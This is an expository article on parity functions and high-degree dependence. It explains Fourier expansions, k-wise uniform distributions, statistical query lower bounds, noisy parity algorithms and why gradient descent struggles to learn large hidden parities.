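# Parity functions, the limits of learning from averages, and whether natural data contains high-degree dependence

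## What is a parity, and why do low-order statistics miss it?

A parity is the product of a chosen set of bits, each written as +1 or −1. The product is +1 when an even number of the bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Engineers add parity bits to messages so that a receiver can detect a flipped bit, and logicians call the two-bit case "exclusive or" (XOR). In statistics and machine learning theory, parities are the standard example of a pattern that involves many variables at once and cannot be detected in any smaller group of them. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so someone who sees all the bits except one can only guess it.

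Much data analysis relies on averages over one or two variables at a time, such as means, variances and correlations. If photographs, texts or recordings of neurons contained important parity patterns, these methods would miss them, and standard neural network training might also have difficulty finding them. Whether real data contains such patterns is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one, and both parts need exact definitions.

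### From two coins to a general rule

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reveals only that they match. Each coin is still heads with probability one half, but anyone who saw the first coin would now know the second. If heads is written as +1 and tails as −1, the coins match when x₁x₂ = +1. Covariance, an ordinary statistic, detects this dependence. It is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, as large as it can be.

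Now suppose we toss three coins and learn that the number of tails is even. Four equally likely outcomes remain: no tails, or tails on exactly two of the three coins. Across these outcomes, the first two coins show each of their four combinations once, as two independent coins would. The same holds for the other two pairs. All three covariances are therefore zero, although any two coins determine the third. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) analyses this system in its 0-and-1 form, as the XOR gate. Replacing 0 with +1 and 1 with −1 turns addition modulo 2 into multiplication. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (2020) uses the same gate to illustrate that an analysis built only on pairwise statistics ignores such effects completely.

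A moment is the average of a product of variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the product. Low-order moments are those of low degree. A mean is a moment of degree 1, and a covariance is a moment of degree 2 when the means are zero. Because the square of +1 or −1 is 1, no bit needs to appear twice in a product, so n bits have 2^n − 1 moments worth computing, one for each non-empty set of bits.

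The same products are also the building blocks of functions. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a textbook on the subject, proves that every real-valued function of n such bits equals one and only one weighted sum of parities. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

This sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The function's degree is the number of variables in its largest term with a non-zero coefficient, so the majority vote has degree 3. A parity of k bits is a single term of degree k. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses these definitions to study transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

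The expansion works because any two different parities are uncorrelated under independent fair coins, however much their bits overlap. For example, the parity of bits 1 to 20 has zero correlation with the parity of bits 1 to 19. Every non-empty parity averages zero, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, and each of those is zero. The product of two different parities is also a non-empty parity, because the bits they share square to 1, as in x₁x₂ × x₂x₃ = x₁x₃. This product therefore averages zero too, so the two parities are uncorrelated.

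Each Fourier coefficient is therefore the average of the function times the corresponding parity, which is the correlation between the two. For a function with values +1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so each square is the share of the function's "weight" on that term. The majority vote has three quarters of its weight on single bits and one quarter on the triple product, while a three-bit parity has all of its weight on the triple product.

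### The even-parity distribution

The announcement about the coins generalises to any number n. Toss n fair coins and keep only the outcomes whose product is +1. Half of the 2^n strings survive, all with the same probability, and one formula covers the survivors and the excluded strings alike:

p(x) = 2^(−n) (1 + x₁x₂⋯xₙ).

The bracket equals 2 if the product is +1 and 0 if it is −1.

We get the distribution of the first n − 1 bits by adding the probabilities for xₙ = +1 and xₙ = −1. The product term has opposite signs in the two probabilities, so it cancels, leaving 2 × 2^(−n) = 2^(−(n−1)). This is the probability of each string of n − 1 independent fair coin flips. The same argument works whichever bit we leave out, so every group of n − 1 bits, and hence every smaller group, is exactly uniform.

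The moments follow in the same way. Under p, the average of the product of a set of bits is its fair-coin average plus the fair-coin average of the same product multiplied by x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The first term is zero for any non-empty set. In the second term, the bits in the set cancel, leaving the parity of the bits outside it, which also averages to zero unless the set contains every bit. So every moment of degree below n has its fair-coin value, and the moment of degree n is 1 instead of 0.

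O'Donnell and Zhao (2018), in *On closeness to k-wise uniformity*, trace the study of such distributions to work by Rao in 1947. They define a distribution as k-wise uniform if every k of its bits look like fair independent coins, and recall that this holds exactly when all moments of degree 1 to k are zero. *On the tightness of Tietäväinen's bound for distributions with limited independence* (2017) gives an equivalent condition, that every polynomial of degree up to k has the same average as under fair coins. The even-parity distribution is (n − 1)-wise uniform, so an analyst with unlimited data could compute every polynomial statistic of degree up to n − 1 and get the same values that fair coins give.

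If n fair bits are dependent but any n − 1 of them are independent, the dependence must be a parity, either exact or noisy. Every moment of degree 1 through n − 1 is zero, so only the degree-n moment, c, is free, and the distribution is 2^(−n)(1 + c·x₁x₂⋯xₙ) with c between −1 and +1. *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions* (Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled, 2012) identifies the two extreme cases, even parity at c = 1 and odd parity at c = −1. Every other case is a mixture of these two.

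Entropy can be used to measure how much information the coins share. It is measured in bits, which here are units of information rather than two-valued variables, and a variable spread evenly over 2^h values has an entropy of h bits. Each of the n coins has an entropy of 1 bit, so their separate entropies add up to n. Their joint distribution is spread evenly over 2^(n−1) strings, so its entropy is n − 1. The gap is one bit whatever the value of n, so a hundred coins under an even-parity rule share as much information as two matching coins. In *Network information and connected correlations*, Schneidman, Still and colleagues use this gap, the multi-information, as a general measure of how far a set of variables is from independence. They report the same result for the XOR gate, with one bit in total and zero for every pair.

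Mutual information applies the same subtraction to two groups A and B. It is the entropy of A plus the entropy of B minus the entropy of both together, and it is zero only if the groups are independent. Any split of the n bits into two non-empty groups gives n − (n − 1) = 1 bit. If even one bit is left out, the mutual information is zero, because the remaining n − 1 bits are independent. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical case of synergistic information, which is information about a target that a group of variables provides together but no single variable provides. The two inputs together provide one bit about the output, but neither provides any alone. A parity of more than two fair coins also meets a stricter condition, because no smaller part of the group provides any information about the output.

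### Two blocks that share one bit

Researchers often use linear methods to compare two sets of measurements, such as those from two brain regions or two halves of an image. Linear here means that the method uses only the means and covariances of the variables. One example is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Another is canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. It takes two groups of variables and finds a weighted sum of each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is called the first canonical correlation. The method then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

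Consider two blocks of three bits, A = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and B = (b₁, b₂, b₃), constrained only so that their parities agree, a₁a₂a₃ = b₁b₂b₃. This is the even-parity distribution on six bits. It covers 32 of the 64 strings, so the joint entropy is 5 bits, while each block alone is uniform and has an entropy of 3 bits. The blocks therefore share 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 bit of information, because block A determines the parity of block B.

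Canonical correlation analysis misses the dependence between A and B. It relies on the nine covariances between a bit of A and a bit of B, which are all zero because they are moments of degree 2 and every moment up to degree 5 vanishes. Every weighted sum of A is therefore uncorrelated with every weighted sum of B, and all canonical correlations are exactly zero. Principal component analysis on the six bits misses it too, because their covariance matrix is that of independent fair coins, with the same variance in every direction. Of the 63 moments of the six bits, only the average of a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂b₃ differs from its fair-coin value.

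Some simple functions can detect the dependence between blocks A and B, even though the linear method misses it. The joint probability is 2^(−6) times 1 + (a₁a₂a₃)(b₁b₂b₃), so the covariance between *any* function f of block A and any function g of block B equals the Fourier coefficient of f on a₁a₂a₃ times the Fourier coefficient of g on b₁b₂b₃. If either function has degree 2 or less, its coefficient is zero and so is the covariance. Adding all pairwise products to the list of variables would therefore not help the linear method. But the majority vote, which was not designed to detect parities, has a coefficient of −½ on the triple product, so the majority of A and the majority of B have a covariance of ¼.

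With 50 bits in each block, the same rule applies to all 100 bits together. The joint entropy is 99 bits, and the blocks still share one bit of information. An analyst who suspected some interaction might test every single bit of block A, and every product of two to five of its bits, against block B. That makes 2,369,935 candidates. None of them correlates with any function of block B, because any 49 bits of A are jointly independent of the whole of B. The 100 bits have roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ moments, and only the mean of the product of all 100 bits differs from its fair-coin value.

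The majority vote does surprisingly well even here, because the parity includes every bit of the block. With 51 bits a block (an odd number avoids ties), the two majorities still correlate at about 0.013, which a sample of some tens of thousands of strings would show clearly. But Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that when a parity covers an unknown subset of the bits, a guess at the subset that is wrong by a single bit has zero correlation with the true parity, just like a guess that is wrong throughout. Learners that rely on correlations therefore need a lot of computation to find the subset.

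### Biased bits and other variables

The exact zeros depend on fair coins. Take k independent bits, each with mean m, so that m = 0.5 corresponds to a coin that lands heads three times out of four. How strongly does their parity now vary with any one of them? Multiplying the parity by one of its own bits removes that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, with average m^(k−1). The parity itself averages m^k and the single bit averages m. The covariance is therefore

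m^(k−1) − m^k · m = m^(k−1)(1 − m²).

When m = 0 and k is at least 2, this covariance is zero. For three bits with m = 0.5 it is about 0.19, which any correlation table would show. For twenty bits with the same mean it is about 0.0000014, and an analyst would need on the order of a trillion examples to distinguish it from sampling error. With m = 0.9, the covariance for twenty bits rises to about 0.026. How easily correlations reveal a parity therefore depends on both the number of bits and their bias.

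*Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) uses a version of the Fourier expansion for independent bits of any bias, with basis functions that it credits to Bahadur. Each basis function is a product of standardised bits, where standardising a bit means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In this basis, a parity of biased bits has terms of every degree. For three bits with m = 0.5, about 14% of the squared weight is on single variables, 42% on pairs, 42% on the triple and the small remainder on the constant. With fair bits, the same parity function has all its weight on the triple.

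Degree also depends on the number system in which a function is written. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) give two ways to write the parity of k bits as a polynomial. With real coefficients and bits of ±1, the polynomial has degree k. Over the field with two elements, where bits are 0 and 1 and addition is modulo 2, parity is the sum of the bits, so its degree is 1. Noiseless parities are therefore easy to learn by solving linear equations modulo 2, a method that does not use averages.

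The degree of a function depends on the choice of variables, even if we keep ±1 bits and real coefficients. Let the x's be independent fair coins, and replace them with their running products: y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁x₂, y₃ = x₁x₂x₃ and so on. The y's are also independent fair coins and hold exactly the same information. The parity of the first twenty x's is now the single variable y₂₀, which has degree 1, while the plain bit x₂₀ is now the product y₁₉y₂₀. If the instruments in the earlier example had recorded running products in both blocks, the last variable of A would always have equalled the last variable of B, and canonical correlation analysis would have found a correlation of 1.

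A third way to compute a parity is from the sum of its bits. If k bits sum to s, then (k − s)/2 of them are −1, and the parity is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. A wave with the right period, applied to the sum, therefore computes the parity. Barak and colleagues use this in their experiments, where a single artificial neuron that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a sine-like function can represent any parity, including one of degree 20 in the raw bits.

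The freedom to choose variables matters for real data because nothing in nature singles out pixels, letters or the firing of single neurons as the right ones. Any claim that a dataset has low or high degree therefore applies only to the variables in which it was recorded. Some choices of variables are still more defensible than others, particularly the variables that a learner actually receives.

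### A label's degree and the order of dependence in data

People often use "high-order structure" to mean two different things. When the goal is to predict a label y from inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it means the degree of y as a function of the inputs. When the data has no label, it means the order of a dependence, which is the number of variables one must examine together to detect it.

The degree of the label can differ greatly from the order of dependence among the inputs. In the learning problem that Barak and colleagues study, the inputs are independent fair coins and the label is the parity of k of them, so the label has degree k although the inputs have no dependence of any order. The six bits in the two blocks of three have a dependence of order six, but if all six are inputs and the label is a copy of a₁, the label has degree 1 and a linear method predicts it perfectly.

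If we treat the label as one more variable in the dataset, the k relevant inputs and the label together follow the even-parity distribution on k + 1 bits. A parity label of degree k on fair coins therefore amounts to a dependence of order k + 1. This relation does not hold for labels in general. For example, the logical AND of two random inputs has the Fourier expansion ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ in O'Donnell's encoding, with −1 for "true". The last term gives it degree 2, the same as XOR, but the three variables (two inputs and an output) have no dependence that only triples show.

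Schneidman and colleagues find no purely three-way dependence in the AND gate. They take the most random joint distribution that agrees with the tables for all pairs of variables, then measure how far its entropy falls when the full three-way table is added. For XOR it falls by one bit, which is all of the multi-information. For AND the multi-information is about 0.81 bits, but the entropy doesn't fall at all. The pair tables show that the output is true a quarter of the time and never when either input is false. It can therefore be true only when both inputs are true, which also happens exactly a quarter of the time, so the pair tables determine the whole joint distribution. This includes the AND gate's triple moment, which is not zero but adds no information.

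Measures of dependence differ in which of the two questions they address. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) illustrates this with the dual total correlation, which is the joint entropy of all the variables minus the sum of each variable's remaining uncertainty given the others. For the XOR gate it is 2 bits, while the two inputs provide only 1 bit about the output. The values differ because the dual total correlation treats all three variables alike, whereas synergy in the usual sense requires first choosing which variables are inputs and which is the target.

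Dependence among the inputs can make the degree of a label ambiguous. The Fourier expansion is unique only if every string of bits can occur. In the six-bit data only half of the strings occur, and on those the product a₁a₂a₃b₁b₂ always equals b₃, so a label defined as the parity of those five bits is the same as the single bit b₃ on every example.

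## Why is parity hard for learners that see only averages?

Suppose the inputs are 100 independent fair coins and the label is the parity of ten of them, but the learner does not know which ten. Even a guess with nine of the ten coins right has zero correlation with the label, so the learner cannot tell from averages whether it is getting close. Learning theorists have used this fact to prove a lower bound on the work required of any learner that receives only averages. The bound applies to a model that Michael Kearns introduced in 1993 to find algorithms that tolerate wrong labels.

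### Statistical queries and noisy labels

In the standard model of learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, a learner draws labelled examples at random and must find a rule that predicts almost all new labels correctly. An efficient learner does this in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits. Angluin and Laird later added noise to the model by reversing each label with a fixed probability η below one half. Many algorithms fail under this noise because they rely on single examples. For instance, one method for learning conjunctions (rules such as "x₁ and x₄ and x₇") permanently discards a variable after one example contradicts it.

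*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, by Kearns, defines a model in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only send statistical queries to an oracle, an idealised source of answers. A query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and +1, and a tolerance t. The oracle returns any number within t of the average of q over random examples. The query q = x₁y, for example, measures how strongly the label correlates with the first bit. An efficient learner may send only polynomially many queries, and 1/t must also stay below a polynomial. The limit on 1/t keeps the model realistic, because an average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so estimating it to within t takes about 1/t² examples.

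Because y is always +1 or −1, we can write every query as

q(x, y) = g(x) + y·h(x),

where g is half the sum of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and h is half their difference. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey of the field, credits this split to Bshouty and Feldman. It makes the effect of noise easy to see. Wrong labels do not change the average of g, and they multiply the average of y·h(x) by 1 − 2η. A learner that knows η can estimate both averages from noisy examples and divide the second by 1 − 2η. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the factor is one half, and the learner needs about four times as many examples for the same accuracy.

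Kearns proved that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy examples, at any noise rate below one half. The learner does not need to know the rate in advance, because it can try a series of values and keep the hypothesis that agrees best with the data. He also found that almost every efficient learning algorithm of the time could be adapted to use statistical queries. The notable exception was the algorithm for parities, and he proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them.

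### How many parities one query can rule out

The proof needs only the Fourier expansion. Let the inputs be fair independent bits, and let the label be the parity of an unknown set S, chosen from a list of N candidates. The average of a query is then

average of g + average of h(x) × (parity of S).

The first term does not depend on S, and the second is the Fourier coefficient of h at S. So the answer to any query, however complicated, depends on the hidden parity only through that one coefficient.

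Most of these coefficients must be small. The squares of all the Fourier coefficients of h add up to the average of h², which is at most 1 because h lies between −1 and +1. If r coefficients are larger than t in absolute value, their squares add up to more than rt², so r is less than 1/t².

Suppose the oracle answers every query with the first term, the average of g. This answer is valid for every candidate whose coefficient is at most t in size, so each query rules out fewer than 1/t² candidates, and narrowing N candidates down to one takes more than t²(N − 1) queries. While two candidates remain, the learner cannot be sure of predicting well, because two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no rule can match both on more than 75%. If M equally likely candidates remain, the squares of any rule's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so its expected accuracy is at most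 ½ + 1/(2√M), which is barely better than guessing when M is large.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits from 100. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million candidates, so the learner needs about 17 million queries. Each answer would take about a million examples to estimate. The learner could reuse one sample for many queries, so the difficulty is mainly computation rather than data. Greater precision reduces the number of queries, but the number of queries times 1/t², where t is the tolerance, can never fall much below the number of candidates. At a tolerance of about 0.00000024, the bound drops to a single query, whose answer would take about 17 trillion examples to estimate.

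We count a million exclusions per query because one query can test several parities together, even though the obvious query tests only one. For example, the majority vote of three bits correlates with each bit, so one query can check all three. A majority of three parities on separate groups of bits works the same way.

The oracle in this proof always gives the least helpful answer allowed, whereas the errors in real averages come from sampling. Yang considered an "honest" oracle that draws fresh examples for each query and reports their actual average. Even with this oracle, Reyzin recounts, a learner needs a total number of examples at least proportional to N to learn a class of N uncorrelated functions.

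In his original proof, Kearns showed that the exact answer to a yes-or-no query about a random parity on n bits has variance at most 1/2^(n+2) over the choice of parity. With 100 bits, the answer typically varies by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ from one parity to another, which is far too little to detect with any realistic sample.

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) extended the argument from parities to every class of functions. It defined the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in size. If every tolerance is at least d^(−1/3), a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do appreciably better than chance. For parities of ten bits among 100, this gives a minimum of about 13,000 queries at a tolerance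 of 0.00004. The direct argument gives about 26,000 at the same tolerance because it uses the fact that parities are exactly uncorrelated. *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (Szörényi, 2009) gave a much shorter proof of a result of this kind.

The general theorem also implies that some familiar classes are hard to learn. A decision tree predicts a label by checking one variable at a time. A tree that checks ten bits in turn has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and can represent any function of those bits, including their parity. With 1,024 variables to choose from, trees of this size can represent about 3 × 10²³ different ten-bit parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues conclude that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn decision trees of polynomial size even slightly better than chance on uniform inputs. This applies to ID3, a widely used program for growing decision trees, and to its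 variants. The result is about the worst case, and many trees that people want to learn contain no large parity.

### Finding a noiseless parity by elimination

If the labels are correct, a learner that sees individual examples can find the parity by Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, applied modulo 2. When two input strings are multiplied bit by bit, the parity of the result is the product of their parities. The learner can therefore combine examples until it has a string with a single −1, whose label shows whether that bit belongs to the parity.

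Take four bits and an unknown parity, with these four examples:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | − | − | + | + | − |
| B | + | − | − | + | − |
| C | + | + | − | − | + |
| D | − | − | − | + | + |

Multiplying A by D gives the string + + − +, with label −. Only x₃ is −1 in this string, so x₃ must be in the parity. Multiplying B by this example for x₃ leaves −1 only at x₂, with label +, so x₂ is not in the parity. Multiplying C by the example for x₃ leaves −1 only at x₄, with label −, so x₄ is in the parity. Multiplying A by the example for x₂ leaves −1 only at x₁, with label −, so x₁ is also in the parity. The hidden parity is x₁x₃x₄, which agrees with all four labels.

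No average of the labels would have helped here. The method works because the four strings are independent, meaning none is a product of the others. Random strings are sometimes not independent, so the learner draws a few extra. According to Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, the learner needs n examples plus a number of order log n. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the parity more than 999 times in 1,000, whether it involves ten bits or fifty. The elimination takes on the order of a million elementary steps. Kearns's lower bound is therefore not due to a lack of information in the examples.

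### What wrong labels change

When the learner multiplies examples, it multiplies their errors too. The product of s labels is correct only if an even number of them are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model*, calculate the probability of this as

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

With 100 bits, elimination typically combines about 50 examples to isolate one bit. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the result is more accurate than a coin flip by less than one part in 10¹⁵. The learner could instead keep drawing sets of 100 examples until it found one with no errors, but at this noise rate it would need about three trillion draws. A noise rate of 1% does much less harm, since more than a third of such sets would have no errors. For any fixed noise rate, however, the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the number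 of bits.

The data is still enough to identify the parity. In the earlier example of ten bits among 100, with a quarter of the labels wrong, the true parity matches about 750 labels in a sample of 1,000. The chance that any of the 17 trillion wrong candidates matches as many as 650 is less than one in a million. A learner that tested every candidate would almost certainly find the right one, but finding it in less time is difficult.

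Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster way by combining fewer examples. Their algorithm divides each string into blocks and groups the examples whose last blocks match. Within each group, it picks one example and multiplies the others by it, which turns their last block into all +1s. It repeats this for the next block until only the first block still varies. Each remaining string is a product of 2^(a−1) original examples, where a is the number of blocks, so the labels keep more signal than under ordinary elimination.

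For 100 bits in four blocks of 25, each surviving string combines eight examples. The algorithm starts with about 134 million examples and loses at most 34 million in each of three rounds. Enough remain to find a string with a single −1 about 63% of the time. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, that string's label is right about 50.2% of the time, so the learner must repeat the process several hundred thousand times, with new examples, before a majority vote can reliably show whether one bit belongs to the parity. This takes an enormous amount of data, but exhaustive search over parities of every size would have to test 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. For n bits, the algorithm with the best block size needs 2^O(n/log n) examples and steps, where O(·) hides a constant factor, while exhaustive search needs about 2ⁿ steps.

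This small saving also showed that some problems can be solved efficiently under label noise but not with statistical queries, a possibility Kearns's work had left open. If the parity uses only roughly the first log n × log log n bits, the block algorithm runs in polynomial time, but no efficient statistical query algorithm exists even for this restricted class.

Finding a sparse parity of k bits among n by trying every candidate takes about n^k steps. For noisy parity, an algorithm by Grigorescu, Reyzin and Vempala (2011) reduces the exponent from k to close to k/2 when the noise is slight, and one by Gregory Valiant (2015) reduces it to about 0.8k at any fixed noise rate below one half. Both exponents still grow in proportion to k.

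Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity exists, because many people have looked for one and failed. Noisy parity is closely related to decoding random linear codes, which coding theorists have long studied, and cryptographers have built public-key encryption on variants of noisy parity. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, whereas Kearns's bound for statistical queries rests on no unproven assumption. If the belief is right, there is also a limit on how well anyone could detect a hidden parity in noisy data.

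### Which learners the bound covers

The statistical query bound applies to a learner that does not know which of many parities it must learn. If there is only one candidate, N is 1 and the learner can output that parity without making any queries. Abbe and Sandon similarly note that a programmer who knows the parity can set a neural network's weights to compute it before training. Short parities are also easier to learn. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 bits, so a learner can test each pair with its own query, and a tolerance just below one half is enough because the true pair has a correlation of 1 and every other pair has a correlation of 0. The proof also assumes fair, independent bits. If the bits are biased, a learner can sometimes find the parity's variables one at a time.

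The bound also requires a nonzero tolerance. A query can equal 1 for one particular string with the label +1, and 0 for everything else. Its average is 2^(−n) if that string's label is +1, and 0 otherwise. Blum, Furst and colleagues point out that an oracle with zero tolerance would therefore reveal the label of any string the learner chose. The learner could then find the parity in n queries by asking about each string with a single −1.

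One possible way around the bound is to query several examples at once, for instance by measuring how often two random examples have the same label and agree on their first bit. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show that queries about groups of up to O(log n) examples do not enlarge the set of classes that a learner can predict slightly better than chance. The result no longer holds for larger groups, and elimination on 100 bits combines about 50 examples at a time.

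Learners that keep only part of each example face a similar limit. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager prove in *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries* that a learner that extracts at most n/4 bits of information from each n-bit example needs exponentially many examples to find a parity. This holds even if the labels are correct and the learner can choose what to extract based on what it extracted from earlier examples. They also consider a network of computers that each hold n/4 examples. About four computers would have a fair chance of finding the parity if they could share everything, but if each can send only n/16 bits, the network needs exponentially many. Gaussian elimination avoids the problem by keeping whole examples, about n² bits in total.

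Most standard learning methods, including principal component analysis and k-means clustering, have a version based on statistical queries. So does gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, if a little noise is added to its steps. Reyzin names Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing (which sorts examples into groups, as the block algorithm does) as the main techniques that have no such version.

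## Why does gradient descent fail on large parities?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. It finds this direction by computing the gradient, a list of how fast the average error changes as each weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Because the gradient is an average over examples, the statistical query bound suggests that gradient descent should struggle with large hidden parities, and a direct calculation confirms this for networks of any design.

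### How little the gradient depends on the parity

The calculation comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the hidden parity, and g(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the error on each example is the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient of the average loss is

average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x).

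The first term is the same whatever the hidden parity is, so everything the gradient reveals about the target is in the second. Each weight has its own entry in g(x), and that entry is a function of the input bits. Its average product with h(x) is therefore its Fourier coefficient on the hidden parity. The squares of an entry's Fourier coefficients add up to the entry's mean square, so over N candidate parities the average squared coefficient is at most the mean square divided by N. Adding up the entries for all the weights gives

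average over parities of |average of h(x)g(x)|² ≤ G²/N,

where G² is the mean squared length of g(x).

For all parities of 30 bits, N is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the root-mean-square size of the informative part is at most G/32,768, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the typical gradient length. A larger or deeper network does not change this ratio. Sampling error also typically shifts the average gradient over a batch of b examples by about G/√b. Reducing that error to the size of the informative part would take about a billion examples per step, whereas Gaussian elimination needs about 40 examples in total.

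The bound cannot be improved in general, because a linear model attains it. If p(x) is a weighted sum of the 30 bits, g(x) is x, and G² is 30. The average of h(x)x is zero for every parity except the 30 single bits, for which it has length 1. Its mean square over all parities is therefore 30/2³⁰, which equals G²/N. This mean can be tiny even when a few parities are easy to learn.

The same bound holds for losses that depend on the label times the output, provided their slope is at most 1. The hinge loss is one example. It is zero when this product is at least 1 and grows linearly as the product falls below 1. Its gradient splits into a part that does not depend on the label and a part multiplied by the label, just as a statistical query does.

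Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a random subset of n bits and labelled uniformly random inputs with its parity. They then used the hinge loss to train a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits it was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The network was large enough to represent the parity. Three ReLU units can together produce a bump at one particular count of −1s, so slightly more than 1.5n units can represent any parity of the bits.

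In another experiment, the network first had to extract the bits from images. Each example consisted of k small images, each with one line sloping up or down, and the label was the parity of the k slopes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained one network on this label alone and another on both the label and the slope of each line. The network with the extra labels learned much faster, even though it trained for 2,500 steps and the other trained for 20,000. The gap widened quickly as k grew, until the network with only the parity label made no progress.

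Shamir proved a similar bound in 2016 for continuous inputs, where the target applies a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. For smooth input distributions, the informative part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the norm of the weight vector grow.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The bound applies to any weights chosen without knowledge of the target, but during training the weights depend on earlier gradients, which may carry faint signals about it. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2018 that these signals do not gradually accumulate in gradient descent with a little random noise.

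Cross-predictability measures the difficulty of a class of targets. It is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently at random from the class. Two draws from N equally likely parities have correlation 1 if they are the same, which happens with probability 1/N, and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability is 1/N. If it falls faster than one over any polynomial in n, a network of polynomial size can't do appreciably better than chance after polynomially many noisy gradient descent steps, whatever its architecture and starting weights. Random parities of k bits meet this condition when both k and n − k grow with n.

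The noise can be exponentially small. Gaussian elimination would still work with that much noise in the labels instead. Abbe and Sandon also proved that training fails even without such noise if it retains only limited information from each example, for instance by changing only a few weights at a time.

The proof compares training on the parity with training on labels from coin flips, which Abbe and Sandon call junk labels. At each step the two gradients differ slightly, and the noise hides the difference. The final weights therefore have almost the same distribution in both cases, and weights trained on coin flips cannot predict anything. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, put this into one formula. The accuracy is at most

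½ + (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4),

where C is the cross-predictability, m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total length of the steps that the average gradients would produce on junk labels.

With the full average gradient, 1/m is zero. For the set of all parities of 100 bits, the last factor is then 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so J/σ would have to be in the hundreds of thousands for the formula to allow even one percentage point above chance. The formula rules out much less with a batch of 10,000 examples, where the factor is 0.1, and nothing with a single example per step.

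These results apply to random noise, while the statistical query bound assumes the oracle gives the least helpful answers it can. These results also apply to the average parity in a class, whereas a worst-case bound only guarantees that some parity is hard.

### When small batches make parities learnable

The formula's limit does not extend to training on single examples. Abbe and Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. This holds even with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients.

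This result requires a specially built network whose starting weights are not random but also don't depend on the target. The weight updates reproduce the steps of another algorithm, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination. The gradient from a single example can carry that example's bits into the weights, but a gradient averaged over a very large batch contains almost no information about any one example.

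Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that what stochastic gradient descent can learn depends on both the batch size b and the precision of the gradient. In their model, every entry of the gradient lies between −1 and +1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is less than 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp), where T is the number of steps and p is the number of weights, it can do no more than a statistical query learner.

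Gradient descent can imitate any learner if its gradients are rounded more finely than about 1/b, the amount by which one example changes a batch average. Suppose an entry of the gradient reports what fraction of the batch has −1 as its first bit. The fraction must be a multiple of 1/b, so the exact count can be recovered despite the rounding. The procedure then adds conditions on further bits, with a fresh batch each time, until only one example in a batch satisfies them all. It reads that example's remaining bits from other entries of the same gradient. Extracting a complete example takes a number of batches proportional to n, and any algorithm can use the examples collected this way.

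The average over a batch of b examples has a sampling error of about 1/√b. When the rounding is much coarser than that, the batch average looks the same as an average over all possible examples. The batch then provides no extra information, so gradient descent does no better than statistical queries.

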